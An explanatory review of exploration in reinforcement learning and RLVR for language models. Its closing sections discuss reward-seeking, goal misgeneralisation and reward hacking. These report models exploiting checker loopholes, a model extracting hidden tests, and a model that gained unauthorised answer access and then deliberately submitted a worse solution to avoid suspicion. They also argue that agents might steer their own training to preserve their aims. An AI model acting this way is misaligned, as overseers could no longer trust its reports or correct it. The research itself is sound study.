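Better exploration raises an agent's return only if the agent learns from what it finds. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to tell the two problems apart. He compares the learned policy's average return with that of the best 5% of episodes the agent produced during training. A small difference means that the agent has learned most of what its experience offers and needs better data. A large one means that it found good behaviour but failed to reproduce it. To compare games, he divides by the progress that was possible:

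gap = (best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − untrained policy)

On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, the gap was about 0.68 for both DQN and PPO, so the agents had covered only about a third of the distance between an untrained policy and their own best episodes. The result was similar when Berseth counted only recent episodes, so the gap did not come only from rare early successes. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents had episodes far better than their average. There was hardly any gap in HalfCheetah, a robot task that current algorithms handle well.

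Adding RND raised the agents' returns, but it improved their best episodes more than the policy, so the gap between the two widened. Larger networks also widened this gap.

However, the measure overstates the failure to learn. Any agent whose returns vary has a best 5% above its average, even if it has nothing left to learn. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the best 5% average about 162. Berseth therefore also used deterministic games, where replaying the best sequence of actions always earns the same score. The gap was still there, but epsilon-greedy exploration caused part of it. In MinAtar's version of Breakout, DQN came close to its best episodes when Berseth switched off the random moves that had been knocking it off good paths. In other games a gap remained, and Berseth concludes that for many hard tasks the larger problem is learning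 from the data. The evidence for that is suggestive rather than firm, because the experiments used only four runs per setting and two older algorithms.

Q-learning with a table can learn from data that another agent collected, if the data cover every state and action. Agents that use neural networks often fail to do this, so their exploration has to do more than supply good data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Schaul and colleagues summarise, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney showed that a passive agent did not learn adequately from the data of another agent of the same design.

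This is probably because a network also estimates the value of actions that are rare in its data, and some of these estimates will be too high. An agent that chooses its own actions soon tries an action it overrates, gets less reward than it predicted and corrects the estimate. A passive agent has to wait for the other agent to try that action, and the other agent may not overrate it. The data an agent needs therefore depend on its own errors, which another agent's exploration policy doesn't take into account.

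Ostrovski and co-authors also tried an easier version, in which the passive agent began as a copy of a high-performing one and trained only on data from that fixed policy. Training still became unstable, and in some cases the copy's performance collapsed. Schaul and colleagues repeated this set-up and found that the actions the copy rated highest kept changing about as fast as in ordinary training. Unlike an agent in ordinary training, the passive copy never acts on those changes, so it doesn't find out which were mistakes.

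## Language models as their own exploration policy

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning terms, the tokens are actions, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a complete answer is an episode. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, producing a *base model*. This model already has a policy when reinforcement learning begins, and it explores by sampling from that policy, usually with no change except to the temperature.

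### Learning from groups of answers

In maths and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the result as the reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method with these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
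2. The checker gives each answer a reward R.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, in proportion to A.

The group mean serves as the baseline. The advantages in a group of 16 depend on how many answers are correct:

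| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

If all 16 answers get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) therefore uses *dynamic sampling*, which filters out prompts that the model always or never answers correctly.

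To learn from a hard problem, the model needs at least one correct answer in the group. If it solves the problem with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶:

| Probability of solving the problem | Chance of a success among 16 answers | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

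### What the base model has to supply

A policy that drew tokens uniformly would almost never reach its first success. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a solution takes 100 tokens, and 1,000 tokens are acceptable at each position. A uniform draw is acceptable 1% of the time, so the chance of a complete solution is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰. A model that picks an acceptable token 98% of the time writes a complete solution in 13% of its answers. At 93% per token, this falls to 0.07%.

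Adding a little uniform exploration, as epsilon-greedy does, would not help much either. With ε = 0.01, a 1,000-token answer would contain about ten random tokens, most of which would make no sense in context. Sampling from the model varies the answer mainly where several continuations are plausible.

The base model therefore has to provide the coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, studies the base model's computational role in exploration. Coverage affects the amount of computation even in the simplest case, where a learner can only sample answers and have them checked. If correct answers have a total probability of p, the learner needs 1/p samples on average to find the first one. An update rule that does nothing until a reward arrives cannot reduce this number.

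But p can change while the model trains on other problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, so p is about one in a million. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 80%, p becomes 11%, and the model starts to earn rewards on the hard problem. The starting policy mattered similarly in the BRIDGE games, where pretraining changed how long PPO needed to learn.

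A softmax gives every token a non-zero probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution. This makes it hard to say what counts as a new ability. The practical question is whether the base model would produce a given solution in a realistic number of attempts.

### Pass@k and the case against new abilities

Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem, the expected value is

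pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, with n at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of sets of k answers from these n that contain at least one correct answer. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single answer, so it is the expected reward that RLVR tries to maximise.

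Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from practically 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The models included Qwen2.5 in several sizes and Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

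The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

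A model can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the GSM8K benchmark, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the GSM8K result. The curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

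Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled answers the base model already tended to write. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning is bounded by the base model's. The probability test is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it used only 16 answers from each model on two problems.

*Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k at every k tested. This fits the coverage argument, because the stronger model's answers include solutions that the weaker one would rarely sample on its own.

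RLVR also did not produce a reward-maximising model in this study. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms. On test problems similar to the training problems, each trained model's pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. All six models therefore earned far less reward than they would have by reliably writing the correct answers that the base model could already find.

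### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but argue that this can happen even when the model learns to solve new problems. If the model gets one of eight answers right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already practically 1. Further updates on the problem can't raise pass@256, but they keep concentrating probability on a few ways of answering, which can make the model forget how to solve other problems.

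Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable problems.

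In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are equal. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so that each update lowered the probability of the wrong answers and left more probability for alternatives. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

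Their proposed method gives the most weight to problems with no correct answers and, at the setting they used, skips those with four or more out of eight. They compared it with a similar method that trains on all problems. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on all problems | Trained mainly on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 76.5% / 94.4% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
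| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% / 80.9% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.7% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

The new method preserved the base model's pass@256, with a small loss in pass@1 on three of the benchmarks. Its only clear gain over the base model at 256 attempts is on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. These results are good evidence that the narrowing is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set.

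*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting views to *primacy bias*, the tendency of a learner to depend too heavily on what it learned first. Its tests are also limited to maths.

### Longer training

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined may have been too short for new skills to develop. *ProRL* (2025) trained for longer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it reported that the range of problems solved kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

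*Scaling Up RL* describes NVIDIA's prolonged RL training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on the logic puzzles. These gains do not settle the dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities, because pass@1 also rises when a model becomes more reliable at what it could already do.

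*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared ProRL with its base model at larger k, meaning more attempts per problem. In one graph-colouring puzzle, the base model solved 14% of instances at the first attempt and ProRL solved all of them, but the base model also reached 100% with 64 attempts. In a version with 20 vertices, the base model solved none in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88% with one and 98% with two. The paper documents both expansion and shrinkage of the model's range, so prolonged training didn't extend it everywhere.

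Puzzles like these probably appear less often in pretraining data than school maths does. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the role of pretraining in a controlled setting where the pretraining data was known. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The model had nothing to gain from problems that were too easy, and it had no successes to learn from when they were too hard. Differences in pretraining coverage could explain much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested maths and programming, which pretraining covers well, while several studies with positive results used synthetic tasks.

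### Combining skills

A model might also acquire a new ability by combining skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each solution was represented as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and tree shapes they had not seen. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weaker on trees that were heavy on the right.

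*Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing maths problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Compared with training on the original problems, training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. The models learned something that transfers to longer chains, but these average accuracies do not show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many attempts.

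*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer. Reinforcement learning improved separate maths skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. For instance, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

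These results are compatible if composition also depends on coverage. A model that performs each step reliably will sometimes combine the steps by chance, and training can reinforce those combinations. Training has little to reinforce when solving a problem requires an idea that the model almost never produces.

### The dispute in 2026

Several papers from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes language models more reliable on standard benchmarks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but solved after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample and all 29 within 64 samples. GSM8K is an easy benchmark, so this test was unlikely to reveal new abilities. The paper adds that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

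*What Outcome RL Buys: Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach* (2026) used harder problems. On 671 physics problems and 276 competition maths problems, the net gain in problems reached was at most about 2 percentage points, and some models lost slightly. Some apparent new ability can come from a trained model finishing its answer within the length limit when the base model does not.

Selection can also make gains look larger than they are. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that neither the base model nor the trained model solved in 16 attempts each, while a third variant solved all eight at least once. The researchers had picked these problems because the variant solved them. When they drew 256 samples, the variant's accuracy on these problems fell from 9.4% to 3.6%, and the paper does not count them as evidence of new abilities.

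The same caution applies to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which examines software tasks that the base model failed in every attempt and the trained model passed at least once. Agents work on such tasks over many steps, using tools, and Yue and colleagues had suggested that such interaction might be necessary for new abilities. But the researchers chose the tasks to see how the model's behaviour had changed, so the comparison does not measure how much training widened the range of tasks it can solve.

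Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end, and takes them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's final output probabilities but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two papers measure different things, so both findings could be right. A new feature also does not necessarily mean that the model can solve problems it could not before.

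The evidence mostly suggests that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable on tasks that pretraining covers well. There is also reasonable evidence that it can add new abilities on less familiar tasks, especially those that build on skills the model already has.

### Losing variety during training

Like other policy-gradient agents, a language model explores less as it becomes more certain. *Entropy collapse* is a sharp drop in the entropy of its token probabilities, often early in training. With GRPO, this can halt learning because the sampled answers become nearly identical and get the same reward.

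NVIDIA found that sampling at a higher temperature, 1.2, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites another study with the same result.

A second remedy changes the *clipping* that GRPO takes from PPO. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. This holds back rare tokens but not common ones. A token at 1% stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit, because a fifth more would be 108%. *Clip-higher* raises only the limit on increases. NVIDIA set it to 0.4, so that a token at 1% could reach 1.4% per batch.

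A third remedy is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and an earlier copy of itself, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The evidence conflicts. NVIDIA found that a penalty with a weight of 0.0001 kept training stable and preserved entropy if the engineers periodically replaced the old copy with a newer one. Yue and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 and got a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without the penalty. The two studies differ in the weight, the replacement of the copy and the starting model, so each result could be right for its own set-up.

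Two other papers trace the entropy collapse to particular tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes adjusting their weight during training. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a narrower group, tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability. In its experiments, entropy rose instead of falling when these tokens were left out of the updates.

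An entropy bonus is harder to use with a language model than in a bandit with a few arms, because nearly all the tokens it would make more probable are nonsense in their context. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a bonus with a fixed weight does not reliably prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the vast number of actions and the length of the answers, and applies the bonus only to selected tokens.

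Larger groups also help keep rare correct answers in the data. In a simulation, *BroRL* (2025) found that with enough samples per prompt, correct answers no longer lost probability during updates. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k only slightly, and the base model still overtook the trained one.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether lost entropy explains why the trained model solves a narrower range of problems. When they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but remained below the base model's. Lost entropy therefore explains only part of the narrowing, because random variation in wording doesn't bring back a solution method that training has made improbable.

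### Random rewards that improved a model

If RLVR mostly strengthens what a model already does, some of its benefits may not depend on accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replacing the usual reward with worse ones. The model began with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
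|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | 21.4 |
| A final answer in the required box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

For other model families, the results were quite different. With random or wrong rewards, Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a behaviour they call *code reasoning*. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%.

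If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for about half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code more often on easier problems. A direct intervention also supports the explanation. Forcing each answer to begin by announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same opening cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A model's existing tendencies thus influence which behaviour can be reinforced.

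### Why a coin flip could have any effect

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping makes random rewards favour, on average, tokens that were already very likely, which reinforces the model's existing habits. With random rewards, an answer's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative and averages zero, so without clipping the updates should cancel out. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops lowering the probability of a 90% token within one batch once it reaches 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, so nothing stops the increases before 100%. For a token at 1%, the limits are 0.8% and 1.2%, the same distance either way.

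Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, for example by making only one update per batch so that no probability could reach its limit. Random rewards then brought no reliable improvement, although individual runs still rose or fell by chance. When every answer received a reward of 0, the model did not change, as the formula for the advantage predicts. The paper's first version left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract, as revised in February 2026, presents clipping bias as the explanation.

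Others dispute it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checkers, gives two rival explanations, one of which is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random or wrong rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers.

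Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 partly support this. Its problems postdate the training data of all the models, and the substitute rewards changed accuracy on them by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. But contamination does not by itself explain why accuracy on MATH-500 no longer rose reliably without clipping.

The other rival explanation concerns the strength of the model. According to the research the review cites for it, the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and random rewards also improve some models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

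Some of the reported gains may come from training compensating for a poor starting prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can change their accuracy before training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise this initial accuracy substantially.

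*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the role of the prompt by training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. Accuracy after 500 steps differed greatly depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the string. The rewards were random in both cases, so the difference came from the behaviour the prompt elicited.

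## Whether an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward

Training with random rewards made one Qwen model more accurate at maths, so a change in behaviour after training on rewards is poor evidence of what a model pursues. High reward is poor evidence too, since a robot that cares about deliveries and one that cares only about the reward for them can have identical training records. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated whether training on reward tends to produce the first kind of agent or the second, and much of the debate is about exploration.

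### From incomplete exploration to motives

One side of the debate holds that trained agents usually do not aim at reward. It defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

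Suppose the button is at the junction throughout training and pays 1000 at once. Pressing it returns 1000, compared with 387.4 for a delivery, so the reward-maximising policy is to press. Q-learning with a table would find this policy if the robot kept trying every action. The sceptical argument is that this tells us little about capable agents in the real world:

1. The convergence theorems assume that the agent tries every action in every state again and again.
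2. A capable agent in the real world will not do that, because some actions are traps.
3. Such an agent may also never try the actions that would teach it to go for reward directly, such as pressing the button.
4. The theorems therefore do not apply to it, and they give no reason to expect it to become a reward optimiser.

Similarly, most people who would find some drug extremely rewarding never take it, so nothing reinforces seeking it. If the theorems applied to humans, all of these people would end up crossing the world to get the drug.

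This removes one reason to expect reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that agents will pursue something else. To argue that they will, the sceptics point to how a policy-gradient update works. When the robot delivers a parcel and receives reward, the update strengthens whatever computations led it down the hallway. Those computations may have represented the parcel and the hallway but not the reward. Training also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it favours pursuing reward itself. If reward always follows a delivery, and the only blue wall in the building is at the end of the hallway, then robots that pursue reward, deliveries or blue walls all earn the same return, so something other than return must determine which of these a robot learns to pursue.

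Revisions have narrowed the argument. A 2023 revision limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, in which the agent does not learn to predict the results of its actions. A 2025 revision acknowledges that the original argument overlooked pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders, so the model may reason about them from the first episodes of reinforcement learning, which can then reinforce that reasoning.

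### When reward and the task differ during training

Critics reply that reward and the task seldom match exactly. Suppose a language model learns to program and receives reward for passing a set of tests. It passes 90% of the time when it tries to write correct programs, and 92% of the time when it tries to work out what will pass, because some tests are too lenient and others check for something the user did not ask for. Training then favours aiming at the tests wherever the two approaches differ. The model can discover this without unusual exploration, because the approaches already differ on ordinary tasks. On this view, incomplete exploration can lead an agent to pursue the task only if the reward matches the task perfectly in the situations the agent meets.

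The effect of such a small advantage can be roughly estimated by treating the two approaches as the arms of a bandit, with average rewards of 0.92 and 0.90, and applying the average policy-gradient update at every step with a learning rate of 0.1. If the model initially aims at the tests in 1% of its attempts, this share reaches half after about 27,000 steps. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 250 million steps. These figures are only an illustration, because a neural network does not store its aims as two separate arms. They do suggest that both sides are partly right. An approach with a small advantage can eventually become the more common one, but training can strengthen reasoning about reward only after that reasoning has occurred, and pretraining may determine how often it occurs at the start.

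Factors other than reward also affect which aim the agent learns. For example, engineers often add a penalty that favours simpler networks, and this could favour an aim that earns slightly less reward.

The sceptics also argue that the order of events matters. Suppose reward and deliveries always coincide in the robot's first thousand episodes. The robot might come to pursue deliveries, reward or both, and no theory reliably predicts which. If it comes to pursue deliveries, and later becomes capable enough to understand its own training, it may foresee that pressing the button would lead to updates that make it care less about deliveries. It then has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a person has a reason not to try an addictive drug. The training data would contain no button presses, so no update would make pressing more likely. The agent would have chosen not to explore fully,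 and that choice could preserve its aim even though pressing the button would bring reward without a delivery.

This defence works best when reward and the task differ in a few recognisable places, such as a button that a robot can stay away from. If a model's tests are slightly wrong on every task, the model cannot avoid the difference, because every training episode gives a small advantage to trying to pass the tests.

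Foresight could instead lead an agent to work hard for reward, so that training leaves its present aims unchanged. Whether this works depends on what the updates strengthen. If they strengthen the thought "press the button", the robot gradually loses its aim of making deliveries. It keeps that aim if they strengthen "press the button now so that I can go on delivering later", although its behaviour during training looks exactly like reward-seeking.

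### Agents that plan

A *model-based* agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and compares plans before it acts, so it can rate actions it has never tried. Suppose the robot has watched another robot press the button and has learned that pressing it gives a reward of 1000. If it chooses plans by their predicted reward, it will press the button at the first opportunity. The theoretical agent AIXI is designed to work this way. Some participants in the debate expect reward-seeking to become more common as agents get better at planning, and think that arguments about model-free agents have little bearing on the systems that matter most for safety.

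However, practical planning agents usually judge a plan by a learned value estimate as well as by predicted reward. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and then uses a learned estimate of how good the position is. If a robot's learned estimate is high for delivered parcels and low for a pressed button, the robot may reject a plan to press the button even though it predicts the reward for doing so. But many model-based agents also train their value estimates on imagined episodes, so an imagined press could raise the estimate for the button even if the agent has never pressed it.

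Human behaviour is uncertain evidence on this question, though both sides cite it. Many people plan carefully and still refuse drugs, or say they would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences, while others organise their lives around pleasure. The human brain also does more than reinforcement learning, so neither pattern shows what an artificial agent trained on reward will do.

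### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, published by Langosco and co-authors in 2022. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

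As long as the coin stays at the right end, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward. An agent that runs right can therefore maximise reward in training and fail once the coin is moved. This result counts against the idea that training on reward automatically produces an agent that pursues reward, because the agent kept running right, which had only coincided with reward. But a small network trained only on a video game could not have learned that it was being trained. A language model can describe its own training, so the experiment doesn't show what one would do.

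More exploration would not have helped, because the coin was at the right end of every training level. The designers would have had to change the levels. In other environments, the informative states do exist, but a successful agent has no reason to visit them.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. Their simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with a goal in the centre. The agent trains on four versions, each with a different background colour and a starting position at a different end of the cross. It can reach the goal in one move. If it only ever makes the best move, it sees each colour with just one position, so during training a rule that picks the move by colour works as well as one that picks it by position. The colour rule is useless when the agent is tested with a white background.

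The agent can also move between neighbouring ends of the cross, though it never needs to. If it does, it sees all 16 combinations of colour and position, and in 12 of them the colour rule gives the wrong move. These extra states don't change the best possible return in training, but visiting them can affect which rule the agent learns.

In a larger experiment, the researchers used Four Rooms, a grid in which the positions of the goal, the doorways and the agent's start vary. They trained DQN on a fixed set of layouts and tested it on new ones. DQN learns from a store of past experience, and in one version they added a small fraction of random moves to this store. Over 20 runs, the training return stayed almost the same and the return on new layouts improved slightly, but the average error in the agent's value estimates increased.

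The errors are probably larger because, after a random move into an unfamiliar part of the grid, the target depends on estimates for actions the agent has hardly tried there. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore propose Explore-Go, which begins every training episode with pure exploration and then lets the agent pursue the goal from wherever it ends up, so that it practises solving the task from unusual states instead of only passing through them. In Four Rooms, this further improved the return on new layouts and kept the value error low. It also improved test results with several other algorithms, mostly on tasks where the agent must reach a particular place.

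Weltevrede and colleagues say that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accurate values. But the comparison with added random moves shows that two agents can earn almost the same reward in training and behave differently in other situations because of what they explored. It doesn't show that either agent has an aim, since an agent that picks its moves by colour may just have a bad rule for reaching the goal.

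### Reward hacking

The CoinRun agent missed its reward by following a habit. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, an agent gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend, and does the intended task worse. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four environments with built-in loopholes. The loopholes involved rules that applied only in some contexts, imperfect measures of success, access to the reward itself, and models that graded their own work. The models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

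How quickly a model learns a hack depends on exploration, just as it does for a real solution. Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem, but one answer in 1,000 happens to exploit a fault in the checker. Few groups of answers will contain such an exploit, but when one does, the exploit is usually the only answer rewarded, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Hacks are therefore easier to learn on hard problems, where genuine attempts rarely earn any reward. The first hack need not be intentional, because a mistake that happens to pass the tests has the same effect on the update.

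Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a classic set of grid-world safety tasks into text for language models. The agent observes one reward, while a hidden score measures whether it also behaved safely. The models often collected a high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden score, without having been trained to do so on these tasks. This could happen because a model pursues the observed reward itself, or because it treats that reward as a description of the task.

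*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from widely used models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. On one of METR's standard set-ups, Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model tested. Anthropic reported that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

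This behaviour is hard to explain as a fixed habit, since the models adapted to how someone would score or check their work. Other hacks could be fixed habits. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may learn to disable difficult tests whenever it meets them without having any general tendency to please a grader. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a model with a quite different long-term goal might hack rewards only to prevent training from changing that goal. Reward hacking is therefore good evidence that a model does not reliably pursue the intended task, but weaker evidence that it pursues reward.

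Højmark and colleagues cite research in which models trained on overt reward hacking also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, known as *inoculation prompting*, partly prevents this. So the same reward can lead to different behaviour on other prompts, depending on how the model understood the situation in which it earned the reward.

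### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To distinguish reward-seeking from pursuit of the task, researchers need situations where the two lead to different choices. They could tell the model in a prompt that the grader and the user want different things, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model seemed loyal to the users because it sided with them, but its reasoning showed that it did so because it expected graders to reward that choice.

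Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, avoid the prompt and change the model's beliefs through training. Their method works as follows:

1. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals. In one collection, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
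2. They train one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe what graders and users like but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style in question.

The result is the gap

R(grader prefers f, user prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, user prefers f),

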